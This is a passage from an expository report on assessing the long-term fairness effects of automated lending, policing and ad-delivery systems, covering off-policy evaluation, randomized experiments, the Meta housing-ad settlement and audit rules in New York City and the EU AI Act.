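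The lending result is more doubtful. Unfairness rose about 2.5 percentage points less under the profit-only lender than under the equal-opportunity lender, but the score counts only the increase from each lender's own starting gap. A profit-only lender whose approval gap stays at 30 points would score 0, while an equal-opportunity lender whose gap rises from 5 to 10 points would score 5 and look worse, although its final gap is a third as large. A developer can avoid this by having FairSense measure the gap itself.

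Simulation takes fewer resources than a real trial. The full policing analysis took about 119 hours of computing. A sample of 35 combinations of factor values, chosen so that every pair of values appeared at least once, took about 40 hours and ranked the factors in the same order.

### What a simulation leaves out

She and her colleagues did not check their simulations against real outcomes, which would have meant deploying every version of a system on real people. They note that their results agree with earlier models by Liu and colleagues and by Ensign and colleagues. This agreement is weak support, because they took many of their assumptions from those studies.

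They also argue that the environment model doesn't need to be exact, since its purpose is to show which uncertainties matter. This is a good defense for uncertainties the developer has thought of, but if the model has no rule for people who stop applying, changing its settings won't reveal that people stop. In Eutopia, the rule for who applies caused much of the wealth gap, so leaving it out would have hidden much of the harm.

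### Reweighting old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under an old policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. It doesn't require a model of how decisions change people, because the records show what happened to them after past decisions.

Suppose the old policy approved a certain kind of applicant 20% of the time, partly at random, and the new policy would approve them 60% of the time. Each recorded approval of such an applicant then counts three times, and each refusal counts as half of one.

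| Decision | Old policy | New policy | Weight | Average score change a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 20% | 60% | 0.6/0.2 = 3 | +10 |
| Refuse | 80% | 40% | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 | −5 |

Among 100 such applicants, the estimate for the new policy is (20 × 3 × 10 + 80 × 0.5 × (−5))/100 = +4 points, compared with −2 under the old policy. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(d_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(d_i \mid x_i)}\,I_i$$

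where $d_i$ is the decision about person $i$, $x_i$ is what the lender knew, and $I_i$ is the later outcome. The fraction is the importance weight.

Large weights make the estimate unreliable. In the example, 100 weighted records are about as informative as 50 ordinary ones. If the old policy had approved only 1% of these applicants, each approval would get a weight of 60, and 1,000 records would be about as informative as 28 ordinary ones. Weights also multiply over a series of decisions. Someone approved five times in a row, each time with a weight of 3, would have a combined weight of 243.

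In *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024) consider the alternative of running the new policy for a few weeks and predicting the long-term outcome from the early results. This works only if the early results capture everything about how a decision affects people later. The British payday loans fail that requirement because they appeared to help in the first two months, and their harm appeared only after several months.

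Saito and colleagues combine the two approaches by basing the weights on early results instead of decisions. Suppose 25% of approved applicants and 15% of refused ones miss a payment on some debt within three months. Under the old policy, 17% of all applicants miss a payment, and under the new policy 21% would. Someone who missed a payment gets a weight of 0.21/0.17, or about 1.2, which is much less extreme than 3. A separate model estimates any remaining effect of the decision. On data from experiments at a music streaming service, this method predicted long-term results more accurately than the existing alternatives. When early results are misleading, the method still depends on the separate model.

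### A model must pass before deployment

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF, an algorithm that uses importance weights to decide whether a new model is safe to deploy. ELF needs past decisions, the probability of each decision under the old model, and a later outcome for each person, such as savings two years after a loan application.

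ELF splits the records in two. It uses 60% of them to find an accurate model that seems likely to pass, then tests that model on the other 40%. The model passes for a group only if

$$\bar{I} - \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1} \ge \tau$$

where $\bar{I}$ is the average of the group's weighted outcomes, $s$ their standard deviation, $m$ their number, $\tau$ the lowest acceptable average and $\delta$ the permitted chance of error. The term $t$ comes from the ordinary t-test. If the model fails for any group, ELF returns no model at all.

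Suppose group B gained 2 points on average under the old policy, and the lender wants the new policy to do at least as well. The lender estimates a gain of 3 points from the weighted records, with a standard deviation of 20. With $\delta$ at 10% and 400 records, the lower bound is 3 − 1.28 = 1.72, so ELF rejects the new policy. With 900 records, the bound is 2.15 and the policy passes. The result also depends on the threshold $\tau$. If the old policy was lowering the group's scores by 10 points, a new policy that lowers them by 8 could pass unless the lender sets $\tau$ to zero.

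The researchers tested ELF on data about young people in US foster care. The model predicted who would have a full-time job after leaving care, and had to improve later outcomes for both Black and white youth. In 500 trials, every model that ELF returned met this requirement. Existing fairness algorithms always failed for Black youth and often failed for white youth. With 1,000 records, ELF's models were 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the others. With 4,096 records, ELF returned a model 91% of the time.

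These results are less impressive than they look because the researchers simulated the later outcomes. In the main test, a positive prediction added 0.9 to a person's outcome whether or not it was correct, and the rest of the outcome was random. A model could therefore pass just by making more positive predictions than the old one in both groups. The other algorithms had no information about later outcomes, so their failure isn't surprising. The experiment shows that the test works when its assumptions are true, but not that lenders or foster care agencies can meet those assumptions.

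### People the old policy never approved

Importance weights, like the reweighting of approved borrowers described earlier, can't make up for missing records. Suppose a lender has always refused applicants with scores below 600, who make up 30% of group B, and the new policy would approve all of them. The records contain only their refusals, which get a weight of 0/1 = 0, so these people add nothing to the estimate. If a loan would lower their scores by 40 points on average, the new policy would lower the group's mean score by 12 points, and the estimate would miss that drop.

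ELF avoids this mistake by considering only models whose decisions the old model might also have made. But a lender then can't use it to find out whether to lend to people it has always refused. Weber and colleagues say the requirement is easy to meet because many classifiers give every outcome some probability. Even then, the lender's decisions often rule out some outcomes. If the lender approves only applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is above 80%, an applicant at 70% has no chance of a loan.

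Off-policy evaluation also assumes that the old decisions depended only on recorded information. This assumption is well supported for the Utah bail decisions in *Triage Score* (2026), because the judges worked from paper files and the researchers obtained everything the judges saw.

Finally, the effects of a decision must stay the same over time and not depend on how many other people are approved. If the outcome takes ten years to appear, the estimate describes the borrowers and economy of ten years ago.

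### Experiments on real people

Comparing outcomes before and after a new system is introduced is easier than running an experiment but much less convincing. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) used this approach to study a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced to prioritize clients for housing services. It found no evidence that the tool significantly narrowed the gap in services between Black and white clients. But the pandemic changed services during the same period, and the comparison assumes that nothing else that influenced staff but went unrecorded changed when the tool was introduced.

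Random assignment removes this problem. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a 17-month experiment with 4,681 children in a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether each child would enter foster care within two years.

A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The Utah bail experiment also kept defendants' assignments the same if they were arrested again. Keeping assignments fixed is essential for detecting harm that accumulates, because researchers can't compare the long-term effects of policies if people keep switching between them. The Los Angeles police trial had this weakness because it changed its forecasting method from day to day.

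Grimon and Mills measured later harm with statewide hospital records, which did not depend on the agency's own decisions. Children whose social workers had the tool went to the hospital with injuries 21% less often, although that result alone could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The number of investigations didn't rise.

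The results by group are much less certain. The estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant combined result because of an error in how the statistical software handled the variables. Only 170 of the children were Black. Without the tool, low-scoring Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were similar, but some of the groups in that comparison may have had as few as 23 children.

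A lending experiment needs about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed payments from 20% to 25%. If the rise occurs only in a group that makes up 10% of applicants, the experiment needs about 24,000 people to show that the policy affects that group differently from other applicants.

### Randomizing borderline loans

A lender can also randomize only its borderline decisions. Karlan and Zinman (2011), in *Microcredit in Theory and Practice*, did this with a bank near Manila that made three-month loans to small businesses at about 60% annual interest. The bank rejected everyone who scored below 31 out of 100 and approved everyone who scored above 59. A computer gave applicants who scored 31 to 45 a 60% chance of approval and those who scored 46 to 59 an 85% chance. These two groups included 1,601 people, or 74% of applicants.

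Researchers surveyed them 11 to 22 months later. People assigned to approval had slightly fewer businesses and about 0.3 fewer employees on average than those assigned to rejection. Their well-being was also slightly lower, though the evidence for this was weak. Stress rose among men but not among women. Only about 160 men answered the survey, so the experiment could have missed other important differences between the sexes.

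Such experiments can fail for practical reasons. More than a quarter of the people assigned to be approved never got a loan, and 30% of the sample didn't complete the survey. The researchers dropped one branch after discovering that an employee had altered the random assignments.

Online companies run experiments constantly and can reuse them to look for unequal effects. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how LinkedIn compares the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality, between users with and without a new feature:

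$$A = 1 - \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^{1-\epsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\epsilon)}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is a user's activity, such as visits to the site, and $\epsilon$ sets how much the company dislikes inequality. Suppose a feature doubles average visits from one to two. If everyone makes two visits, the index is 0. If half of the users make four and half make none, the index is 0.5 when $\epsilon$ is 0.5. Discounting the new average by half gives one visit, the same as before the feature, so by this standard the unequal increase counts as no gain.

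LinkedIn can apply the index without knowing anyone's race or sex, and it used the index to analyze thousands of experiments. But the index can't show who lost job opportunities. It stays the same if a feature moves them from women to men without changing the overall spread.

### Spillovers, cost and ethics

Treating one group in an experiment can affect the other. If the Colorado tool had drawn investigators toward some households, children in the others might have been worse off, which would have made the tool look better than it was. Grimon and Mills checked whether those children did worse on days when more households had the tool and found no sign of it, but their estimates were imprecise. Social workers could also have applied what they learned from the tool to every household, which would have made its effect look smaller.

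A borrower's new shop may take customers from a neighbor who was refused a loan. Karlan and Zinman suggest randomly varying the share of applicants approved in each area, then randomly choosing which applicants to approve. Researchers can then compare refused applicants in areas with many loans to those in areas with few.

Another kind of spillover occurs if a decision agent's old and new policies use the same records, as the two forecasting methods did in Los Angeles. To avoid this, a lender would have to keep separate records for each policy and retrain each one only on its own results. The Colorado experiment didn't test for a feedback loop, because the tool had learned from records made between 2010 and 2014.

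Businesses usually object to long experiments because they are expensive and slow. Saito and colleagues point out that a year-long experiment can delay better ideas and expose users to a poor policy for a year. The ethical objection is more serious, since an experiment can measure harm only by letting it happen. The Manila applicants did not know that their rejection was partly due to chance.

Randomizing is easiest to defend for borderline cases, where nobody knows whether a loan would help. Refusing people who clearly qualify is much harder to defend, and Karlan and Zinman warn that this could also discourage them from applying elsewhere. If there is already good evidence that the old policy hurts people, keeping a small group under it is not harmless, even though nothing changes for them. A sequential test would let the lender stop early if either group was clearly doing worse. Giving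 everyone the new policy at once exposes more people to any harm and makes its cause harder to establish.

### Evidence of cause, and how soon it arrives

Suppose a lender wants to know how a new policy would affect borrowers two years after a decision.

| Method | When the lender gets an answer | What the answer shows about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Before launch | What the policy would cause if the environment model is right |
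| Off-policy evaluation | Before launch, if it has suitable records at least two years old | What the policy would have caused for past applicants, if the old decisions were partly random and the records include everything that influenced them |
| Randomized comparison | Two years after the first decisions | What the policy caused for the people in the experiment |

The lender can use an experiment to improve the other two methods. The measured effects of a loan can replace the assumed score changes in a simulation. Random approvals with known probabilities also provide the data required for off-policy evaluation. For example, the bank could use the Manila records to estimate the effect of approving everyone who scored 46 to 59, weighting each approval in that range by 1/0.85, or about 1.2. For applicants who scored below 31, whom it always refused, it would still have to rely on a simulation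 or start approving a few at random.

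## Case study: supervision of Meta's housing-ad delivery

Lenders can usually choose whether to run such forecasts and experiments. But a 2022 settlement with the US government required Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to build a system that corrects who sees its housing ads and to report every four months on whether the system met agreed fairness targets.

### How neutral targeting can produce a skewed audience

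An advertiser on Facebook chooses a budget and a target audience, such as adults in Chicago, and Meta decides which of those people see the ad. Whenever a space for an ad comes up on someone's screen, the ads that could fill it compete in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

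The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a given user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta generally also sets the bid for the advertiser.

Suppose an advertiser bids $5 per click for an apartment ad, and Meta predicts that 1.2% of women and 1.0% of men will click. Ignoring ad quality, showing the ad is worth 6 cents for a woman and 5 cents for a man. If the best competing ad is always worth 5.5 cents, the apartment ad wins every auction for women and loses every auction for men. Competing bids vary in practice, so actual skews are less extreme, but a small difference in predictions can still become a large difference in who sees an ad. Meta also faces the selective labels problem, since it learns about clicks only from people who saw the ad.

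The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) alleged that Meta had broken the Fair Housing Act in three ways. Two involved ad targeting: until at least 2019, Meta had let housing advertisers include or exclude people by traits such as sex, and it had offered a tool that used protected traits to find people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. The third involved ad delivery, where Meta's prediction algorithms allegedly relied partly on protected traits and steered some housing ads away from people the advertiser had wanted to reach.

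Meta denied any wrongdoing. No court ruled on the allegations because the two sides filed their settlement together with the lawsuit. The changes to ad delivery mattered far more than the civil penalty. Meta paid the maximum of $115,054, which equaled about half a minute of its 2021 advertising revenue.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System. "Variance" here means the gap between the people who could have seen an ad and those who did, not the statistical measure of spread.

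Meta first calculates the eligible ratio, which is each group's share of the audience that could see the ad. It counts everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, and weights each person by the number of ads they saw. If 100 women saw 30 ads each and 100 men saw 20 each, women's eligible ratio is 60%, even though they are half of the people.

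While the ad runs, Meta counts its impressions, the number of times it appears on a screen, and works out what share went to each group. This is the delivery ratio. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes. It also adds random noise to its counts to protect privacy. The variance is then

$$\text{Variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|\,e_g - d_g\,\right|$$

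where $e_g$ is group $g$'s eligible ratio and $d_g$ its delivery ratio. If men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, and the eligible ratio is 50% for each, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Moving 10% of the impressions from women to men would remove the gap. Meta calculates one variance for sex and another for race, with four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

The last step is to adjust the bids. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained a policy to do this. When the ad enters an auction, the policy receives a list of the groups that have had too few impressions so far and a numerical summary of the user's activity. It then recommends raising the bid or leaving it alone. Meta uses one policy for sex and one for race, and raises the bid only if both recommend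 it. In one version of the system, Meta lowers the bid in all other cases. Multiplying the apartment ad's bid by 1.2 for a man would raise its value from 5 to 6 cents, enough to win. After another batch of impressions, Meta measures the variance again.

Meta trained the policies offline, using simulated auctions based on past records, so they didn't have to learn by trial and error on real users. The reward is the number of impressions that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to overserved ones. If men are underserved and a batch of 100 impressions goes to 70 men and 30 women, the reward is 40. The policy never receives any individual's sex or race, but to earn a high reward it has to learn which kinds of activity are more common in the underserved group. It is in effect inferring users' groups from their activity, and Meta adds the noise partly to limit how precisely it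 can do this.

Although the method comes from reinforcement learning, Timmaraju and colleagues treat the problem much like a bandit problem. They assume that changing a bid doesn't affect what users do later, so a policy only has to be optimized for the next batch of impressions. This seems reasonable for balancing a single ad, but it leaves out slower effects, such as people spending less time on a platform that rarely shows them anything useful.

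Meta tested the system on live ads for two weeks. The version that could both raise and lower bids cut the proportion of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race, compared with a control group. Meta's simulator had predicted 92% and 68%. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the smaller live reductions to the extra demands of running the system live and to auctions that the simulator didn't reproduce exactly.

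### Targets, reports and the outside reviewer

The settlement measured success by coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance was at or below 5% or 10%. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced the main targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race. These targets applied to ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and those for ads with at least 300 were slightly lower.

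Meta had to report its coverage every four months, and an outside reviewer had to verify it. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the reviewer, the government consented, and Meta paid the firm. If Guidehouse found that Meta had missed its targets in two consecutive periods, the government could start a dispute process that might end in court.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers the last four months of 2023. Guidehouse followed it in June 2024 with a report on January to April, and in October Guidehouse reported on May to August. Meta met every target in all three periods. The results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions were:

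| Period | Within 10% by sex | Within 5% by sex | Within 10% by race | Within 5% by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |
| September–December 2023 | 94.8% | 86.9% | 82.3% | 63.4% |
| January–April 2024 | 95.5% | 87.5% | 82.9% | 64.3% |
| May–August 2024 | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.5% | 68.8% |

Coverage by race improved over the year, but in the last period about one ad in seven still had a variance above 10%. The system ran on every housing ad, so there was no comparison group. The results therefore show that Meta met its targets, but not how much the system contributed.

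For each ad, Meta gave Guidehouse the total number of impressions by group, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage. Its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly in all three reports. This rules out mistakes in the final arithmetic, but it would not reveal an error in Meta's totals. Guidehouse had no individual records from real ads, so it created a synthetic dataset to test how Meta drew its samples, estimated race and added noise.

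While looking into Guidehouse's test results, Meta discovered a problem with the samples it uses to estimate the eligible ratio. Each sample should contain 6,000 users, but Meta's software often returned fewer. Between November 24 and December 31, 2023, more than a quarter of the samples were incomplete. Meta introduced new software in January 2024. In the next report, Guidehouse found that Meta had left some ads out of its calculations because the advertiser had labeled them as job or credit ads as well as housing ads. By Guidehouse's estimates, neither problem was large enough to make Meta miss a target.

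Guidehouse considered a sample of 385 users large enough to represent an audience. A sample of that size can be off by 5 percentage points, which is as large as one of the thresholds. With 6,000 users, the margin of error is about 1.3 points.

### What the targets allow

A 9-point gap counts the same toward coverage whether the group is large or small. Suppose Black users make up 20% of the eligible ratio, and every housing ad delivers 11% of its impressions to them. The variance is 0.09, so every ad is within 10%, and coverage is 100%. But Black users see 45% fewer of these ads than they would under the eligible ratio. Relative to eligible share, their exposure is (0.11/0.20)/(0.89/0.80) ≈ 0.49 of everyone else's, far below the four-fifths mark.

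The formula also does not account for which group each ad favors. Coverage is the same whether every ad favors one group by 9 points or half the ads favor each group by that amount, but over a year the differences add up in the first case and largely cancel out in the second. The system is designed to correct a pattern of ads favoring the same group, but the targets would not show whether it had failed to do so. Meta's totals list each group's impressions for each ad, so they would be enough to check for such a pattern.

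Imana and colleagues identify three more weaknesses in the terms. First, the targets count impressions instead of people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero.

Second, every ad counts equally toward coverage, regardless of audience size. The race target lets Meta leave 19% of ads above the 10% threshold. Imana and colleagues examined a sample of about 33,000 political ads, because Meta publishes spending and impressions for those. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of the sample's impressions. A company could therefore meet the target while most impressions came from ads above the threshold. They don't claim that Meta did this, but they recommend that the reviewer check for it and that regulators set separate targets for small and large ads.

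The third weakness is leveling down, which means making groups equal by giving the better-off group less. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is half women and half men, but the ad gets 600 impressions among women and 400 among men. If Meta cuts the women's impressions to 400, the variance falls from 0.1 to zero, although men receive no more impressions than before.

The baseline can also shift over time. If women start using Facebook less because they find its ads and posts less useful, they see fewer ads of every kind, and their eligible ratio falls. If it falls from 50% to 40%, an ad that delivers 40% of its impressions to women has a variance of zero. A baseline that reflects use is reasonable for managing a single ad, because Meta can't show ads to people who aren't using Facebook. But it would hide the kind of gradual departure that occurs in simulations of user retention.

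### A test from outside

Imana and colleagues also tested the system themselves, using only tools available to any advertiser. They ran each ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and once without the label. Meta's rules require advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

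Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, then inferred race from location. With six ads, two traits and three audiences for each, they had 36 pairs.

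The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that examined race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. For sex, the variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was little to correct.

But with the system on, the average number of people who saw an ad at least once fell by 9.82%, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Guidehouse couldn't have noticed this, because it received no information about costs. The hair-product ad, which Meta had mostly shown to Black users and women, gave signs of leveling down. In four of its six pairs, both groups saw the ad less when the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other didn't gain a corresponding amount.

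Meta doesn't disclose the eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on. This makes the system look good almost by definition, since those ads will tend to be close to their own average. However, a separate check supports the estimate. Black voters made up about 43% of the voters Meta could match to accounts, almost the same as the estimated 42%. The finding that the system reduced variance by race is therefore convincing.

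The cost increase is less certain for real housing ads. The two copies of each ad ran on different audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition. The housing label could also affect delivery in ways unrelated to the system. The system took several hours to start working, which is a large part of a one-day campaign, so a landlord who advertises for a month might see a different effect.

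The researchers then compared the system with a simpler method. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in every group than the system did, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, and the method requires data on each person's race and sex, which Meta designed its system to avoid using. But the result suggests that ads can reach a fairer audience without reaching fewer people.

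Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. Without a label, about 60–65% of the hair-product ad's impressions went to Black users. The share was 43–44% with the housing label and 55–60% with a job or credit label, so the system achieved much less where nobody supervised it. These figures come from one ad and three audiences, so results might differ for other ads.

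### Meta's position

Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) describes the system's goal as making the people who see an ad more like the audience the advertiser chose. The system met that goal, according to both Guidehouse's reports and the outside test. Meta did not promise that more people would see housing ads or that advertisers would pay the same price.

Meta acknowledged that small ads give the system few chances to correct a gap, that measurements arrive late, and that reducing the gap for one trait can conflict with reducing it for another. It also considered the choice of baseline an open question. Meta does not appear to have published a response to the 2025 test.

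### After June 27, 2026

The court's supervision was due to end on June 27, 2026, four years after it approved the settlement. No public source shows whether supervision ended that day or continued, or whether Meta still runs the system. The agreement bound Meta only during its term, so it doesn't require the company to keep the system afterward. The latest evidence that the system was running is from July 2025, when *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) described it as in use for ads that advertisers label as housing.

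Public reporting seems to have stopped long before the supervision was due to end. The U.S. Department of Justice last updated its page on the case on January 21, 2025. The page lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest covering the period to August 2024. Prosecutors in New York last updated their page on Meta's compliance on January 24, 2025. Meta still owed reports on about five more four-month periods, and neither page gives their results.

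The government had promised not to sue Meta over the same allegations during the agreement's term. If the term ended on schedule, the promise ended too, but the government had permanently given up its claims from before the settlement. Others can also sue, and Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* reports that a court in Washington, D.C., allowed a separate discrimination case to proceed.

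Researchers might be able to find out whether the system still runs without a lawsuit by repeating the outside test, whose 36 pairs of ads had a combined budget of $1,440. If the housing label no longer changes who sees the ads, Meta has probably turned the system off or greatly weakened it.

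## What the law requires after deployment

Meta had to measure its housing ads every four months because it settled a lawsuit. For most other decision agents, any duty to check again after the first audit has to come from general law.

| Law | Must anyone look again? | At what? | With which data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring rule | Yes, every year | Selection rates or scores by race and sex | Records from one or more employers, or test data |
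| EU rules for "high-risk" AI | Yes, throughout the system's life | Whether the system still meets the legal requirements | Relevant data that the developer collects or its customers supply |
| US credit regulation since July 2026 | No | – | – |

### New York City's yearly audit

Since July 2023, New York City employers may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains what the auditor must calculate. This is the same ratio of selection rates as in the four-fifths test, calculated for each sex, each race and each combination of the two. In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, so the selection rate for Black applicants is 0.84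 times the rate for white applicants.

The rule sets no minimum ratio, unlike the four-fifths test. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, although it may still be liable under other discrimination laws. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This comparison can miss disparities in who is eventually selected. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 candidates are all men. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, yet an employer that interviews only the top 20 would interview no women.

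The auditor normally has to use records of the tool's real decisions, but the rule sets no limit on their age. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants a year from each of two groups and selects 40 from group A every year. It selects 40 from group B in each of the first two years and 25 in the third. Over all three years, the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.35/0.40 = 0.875. In the third year alone it is 0.625, so including the older records makes the new gap look much smaller.

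Pooling data from several employers has a similar effect. If nine employers each select 40% of men and 40% of women, and a tenth employer of the same size selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the pooled ratio is 0.95. The tenth employer may publish that figure as long as it gave the auditor its own data.

Like other checks of selection rates, the audit can't measure equal opportunity or count people who stopped applying.

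### What reviews of the New York rule found

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the rule applies.

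An employer with a poor result also has a reason not to publish it. Nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8, but the published audits are a selected sample, like a lender's records of approved borrowers.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 116 audits published up to November 2024. Just over half had at least one ratio below 0.8. In 83%, data on race or sex were missing for some applicants. Where the auditor disclosed how many applicants lacked these data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, or 28% if those applicants resembled the others. Some audits used invented test data, including scores from a random-number generator, so they did not measure how the tool treats real applicants.

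The yearly repeat audit should be the most useful part of the rule for detecting gradual harm, but it works badly. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier report. Companies sometimes posted the new audit at the old web address, erasing the previous one. Without version numbers, readers often could not tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had changed.

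City officials missed many of the problems too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's enforcement. DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP.

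DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. These changes could lead to more fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But they would not require anyone to compare one year's results with the next.

### The EU's provision on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. These can include tools for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

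This describes the lender that retrains on its own skewed records well. It may not cover the lender that approved 90% of both groups while group B's credit scores fell. That lender could argue that its outputs weren't biased because the approval rates were equal. A developer that replaces its model with a new fixed version every month might also argue that no version continues to learn. The article doesn't specify a fairness measure or a test that would settle such disputes.

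A system that keeps learning doesn't need a new official assessment every time it changes if the developer planned the changes and documented them in the first assessment. Without this exception, a system updated monthly could need a new assessment every month. But the exception leaves the developer's own monitoring as the main way to notice that a planned update has had an unplanned effect.

Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. According to an introductory passage of the Act, reproduced on the website AI Act Explorer, one purpose of this monitoring is to deal with risks from systems that continue to learn.

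### Postponed dates and missing data

Hiring and credit systems were due to comply with Article 15 by August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

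The amendment's introduction doesn't list Article 72 among the postponed provisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* records the monitoring duty as in force since August 2, 2026 for certain regulated products. Developers of hiring and credit systems may therefore have to monitor compliance with requirements that don't apply yet.

Systems already on sale when the requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. This could leave a large gap for decision agents, because an agent can learn a new policy every month while its design stays the same. Regulators might treat a large enough change in behavior as a change in design, but the amendment contains no such rule.

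Developers will also have a lot of freedom over what to monitor. The European Commission had planned to require a standard template for monitoring plans, but it will now publish a voluntary one by September 2, 2027. Flexibility makes sense for products as different as a résumé screener and a medical scanner. But two developers of credit models could then track different measures, and neither would have to follow borrowers' later credit scores.

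Much of the necessary data belongs to the developer's customers. A company that sells a credit model may not know which borrowers repaid, and the bank that does know may not have recorded its applicants' ethnicity. The amendment allows banks and employers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. It states that they have no duty to do so.

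The bank must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and must not give other parties access to it. These limits protect applicants' privacy, but they make it harder to follow a group for five years or bring in an outside auditor.

### Crime predictions about people and places

Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI predictions of whether a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or an assessment of the person's personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

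The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, because a prediction that also draws on other relevant facts may be legal. The ban covers only predictions about people, so place-based software like PredPol generally falls outside it.

Place-based forecasts don't appear on the Act's list of high-risk police uses either. If regulators read the list literally, Article 15 won't apply to the patrol loop, the best-known feedback loop. Even when a police system counts as high-risk, the developer's monitoring may not cover sensitive operational data, which could include the patrol records needed to tell whether recorded crime rose because officers were there.

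### The change in US credit law

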